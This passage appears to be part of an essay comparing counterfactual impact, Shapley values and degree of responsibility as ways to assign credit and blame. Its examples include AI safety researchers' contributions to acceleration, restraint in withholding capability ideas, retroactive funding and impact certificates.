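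The last row shows the biggest problem with using shares here. The donor does best by keeping quiet, and nothing in the agreement makes up for what the donor gives up by speaking. Sempere's price assumes that the donor needed GiveWell to find SCI, but GiveWell publishes its research, so the donor could read it without a deal. A fair share depends on what each side could do alone, and each side can hide or exaggerate that. Agreements like this probably need a longer relationship. If donors regularly hid their plans, GiveWell would start guessing at hidden gifts and lower its recommendations anyway, which would give donors a reason to be open.

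### Holding people to account

Gunnemyr and Touborg distinguish the question of what makes someone blameworthy from the question of how blameworthy they are. In one of their examples, Suzy dislikes an elderly couple and throws a stone through their window to upset them. Everyone can see she is to blame without calculating anything. Formulas such as the degree of blame help mainly with the second question. The first is often harder for the movement, because a critic has to show what people had reason to expect and what else they could have done.

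An exchange in the comments on *What just happened?* shows how much knowledge matters to blame. A commenter told Ngo that Yudkowsky had liked OpenAI's RLHF paper. Another corrected the details, saying that Yudkowsky had praised a follow-up paper on summarising text, particularly its measurements of what went wrong when training pushed a model too hard towards human approval. Ngo still found this surprising, and it moved him a little from thinking that the work had predictably gone badly towards thinking it had been a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight. The exchange didn't change anyone's estimate of how much RLHF accelerated AI, but if Yudkowsky, the movement's best-known pessimist, saw value in this research, it is harder to say that the people doing it should have known better.

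People can judge this only if they know what others believed at the time, which is another reason for the public statements of belief that Ngo asks for. He wants them from individuals because he thinks group statements leave no particular person answerable. He thinks that if Amodei had publicly discussed an intention for Anthropic not to push the frontier, the community and Anthropic's staff could have responded when the company began to do so. Ngo says no employee has publicly resigned over the change.

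Blaming people according to what they knew is hardest on those who kept records. Ngo can criticise Christiano's reasoning in detail because Christiano published so much of it. Ngo thanks him for this, and admits that other people influenced events in ways that are harder to trace. If ignorance were a complete excuse, people would also have a reason to avoid finding out. One answer is to judge people without records by what a careful person in the same job would have known. Another is to expect the heads of powerful organisations to keep such records, and to count it against them if they don't.

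Shapley values can play some part in holding people to account. Sempere suggests averaging a person's Shapley value over the possible outcomes, using either the information the person had or the information the judge has. A plot that failed by luck would still count against the plotter, and a well-meant act that went wrong by luck would count less heavily. But he suspects that Shapley values are too crude for decisions that are mainly about social incentives, and holding people to account is largely about social incentives.

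### Paying for past work

Retroactive funding means paying for work after it has proved useful. One form uses impact certificates, which let whoever did the work sell the credit for it. Investors can buy the credit early, hoping a funder will pay more for it later. In the GiveWell example, the donor is in effect buying a certificate.

Dividing a reward requires shares that add up to the value of the result. If a result worth $1 million needed all ten people who worked on it, a funder who paid each of them for their counterfactual impact would spend $10 million, while paying Shapley shares would cost $1 million. If nine would have worked for nothing, a funder who cares only about encouraging similar work could safely offer the whole million to the tenth. That would seem unfair to the other nine, who would all claim to need payment next time.

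An equal split can stop a worthwhile project from starting. Suppose a result worth 100 units needs two people, and one must put in 60 units and the other 20. If each expects to get 50 back, the first will refuse. A split of 70 and 30 would leave both better off, so people who can bargain before they begin, as the founders of a company do, may do better that way than by using a formula.

For work on AI, a more serious objection is that certificates reward benefits but nobody has to pay for harm. Suppose a project has an even chance of doing 10 units of good or 30 units of harm, so that on average it does 10 units of harm. Its owners can sell the credit for 10 if it goes well and abandon it if it goes badly, so they expect to make 5. InstructGPT's makers could likewise have sold a certificate for its gains in truthfulness without being charged for any acceleration. The funder can avoid this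 by paying no more than the project seemed worth when it started, which is nothing in the imaginary case. But this requires finding out what people could have known at the start, which is as hard for rewards as for blame.

Something like retroactive funding has already happened in the movement. Ngo reports that Jaan Tallinn gave money to some of Ben Hoffman's collaborators for their contributions, but not to Hoffman. Hoffman had criticised OpenAI in 2017, and Ngo thinks the wider community has hardly noticed him.

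### Credit for restraint

Hoffman published his warning, but people who hold back an idea or turn down a job leave even less for others to notice. Jan Kulveit says his group in Prague, which struggled after withholding its ideas for more capable language models, has had more funding since 2026 and is growing reasonably fast. He still thinks restraint earns little credit. He contrasts his group with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whom many people admire for leaving and warning the public about the company. Kulveit suggests that an even more far-sighted Kokotajlo would never have joined OpenAI, and that few people would have heard of him.

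Ngo's career fits this. He says he deserves little credit for leaving OpenAI, since he left mainly because his team was dissolving. He thinks he deserves more for leaving DeepMind in 2020 to do conceptual research at Cambridge, with less money and prestige. Another commenter noted that outsiders usually can't tell people who refused to work at an AI company from people who couldn't have got a job there. Oliver Habryka replied that among the people around him, working on capabilities at one of these companies badly damages a person's reputation. So refusing to work there may earn respect in a small circle, even if it earns little elsewhere.

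To see whether any of the methods could count it, suppose that in Sempere's example of ten people who each hold a copy of GPT-2, the first release does 10 units of damage and later ones do none. The table shows each person's score, with prevented damage counting as positive.

| What they do | Counterfactual impact | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten release | 0 each | −1 each | 1/10 each for the damage |
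| All ten hold back | +10 each | +1 each | 1 each for preventing it |
| Nine hold back and one releases | 0 for each of the nine, −10 for the other | 0 for each of the nine, −10 for the other | 0 for each of the nine, 1 for the other |

All three methods can credit restraint if whoever sets up the calculation counts a release that didn't happen as a benefit. Doron-Arad and Mossel proved that the Shapley axioms give no credit for options not taken, so for the Shapley value this benefit has to be written into the value function. Counterfactual impact blames nobody if all ten release, but if all ten hold back, it credits each of them with preventing all the damage.

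Kulveit's case is closest to the last row, since other people found the same ideas soon afterwards. His group's restraint prevented nothing except perhaps a short period of earlier use, so a method based only on results gives it almost no credit. Expected impact gives a better answer. If one of the ten thought there was a 10% chance that all the others would hold back, holding back had an expected impact of 1 unit, even if somebody later released a copy. Praise is harder to fit in, because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner usually treat doing nothing as the default, and a group that doesn't publish has done nothing. But the default in research is to publish, so withholding an idea counts as a real choice, and their formula would add to the praise if the group lost staff and money by doing so.

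In practice, it is hard to prove that a researcher had an idea and withheld it. One commenter suggested that researchers post a hash of each idea, a short code that hides the text but lets anyone confirm later that it hasn't changed, and reveal the idea once somebody else publishes it. Another had considered this but gave up, because showing that an early idea was any good takes a lot of writing and perhaps some experiments. A third guessed that having an idea is only a small part of the work of making a capabilities advance. Researchers could also post a hundred hashes and reveal only the three that proved right. A generous reward would also encourage people to think up dangerous ideas in order to withhold them.

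It may be easier to take credit away from people who did harm, much as a tax charges polluters, so that those who held back come out ahead by comparison. A commenter who proposed this wanted someone to quantify how much particular people had worsened the race between companies. That would require estimating what would have happened without each of them, but at least their acts are on record. Ngo hopes that small communities will learn to notice people who turn down job offers, and expects those communities to achieve more in the long run. He accepts that they would have to do without anyone who can't keep making such sacrifices.

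### Reporting several measures or averaging them

People who see merit in more than one method sometimes suggest combining them, for example by taking the geometric mean of an actor's counterfactual impact and its Shapley value. With equal weights, this is the square root of their product. The Indian NGO that sent vaccination reminders had a counterfactual impact of 500,000 vaccinations and a Shapley value of 250,000, so its geometric mean is about 354,000. If the government counts as ten bodies, the NGO's Shapley value is 45,454 and the mean falls to about 151,000. The geometric mean therefore still depends on how the analyst divides the actors, and the results no longer add up to the total. It also fails when either number is zero or negative. Each neighbour who phoned the fire brigade would get zero, and the movement's +6 and −1 have no geometric mean.

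The ordinary average of counterfactual impact and Shapley value always exists, but it can hide what the user most needs to know. Suppose two teams could each do a job worth 12 units, and only one is needed. Each team has a counterfactual impact of 0 and a Shapley value of 6, which average to 3. A third team is the only one able to do a job worth 3 units, so its counterfactual impact, Shapley value and average are all 3. A donor who relied on averages would see no difference between the first team and the third. But if the second team is already funded, a grant to the third team adds 3 units, while a grant to the first adds nothing. A prize committee that used averages to divide the 12 units would give the first two teams 3 each and leave 6 unawarded.

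Counterfactual impact and the Shapley value measure different quantities, so averaging them doesn't give a better estimate of either. Averaging one method's results over several possible histories avoids this problem because those results all estimate the same quantity.

Reporting counterfactual impact and Shapley value side by side tells readers more than either figure alone. A counterfactual impact of 0 with a Shapley value of 6 means that somebody else could have done the job, while 12 with 6 means that the actor and a partner needed each other. The drawback is that each side can quote the figure it prefers, so defenders of the movement would choose +6 and its critics would choose −1. Writers can limit this by stating the purpose, the list of actors and the baseline before they give any result. They can also publish the estimates behind the results, such as how much acceleration others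 would have caused without the movement, so that a reader with a different purpose can redo the calculation.
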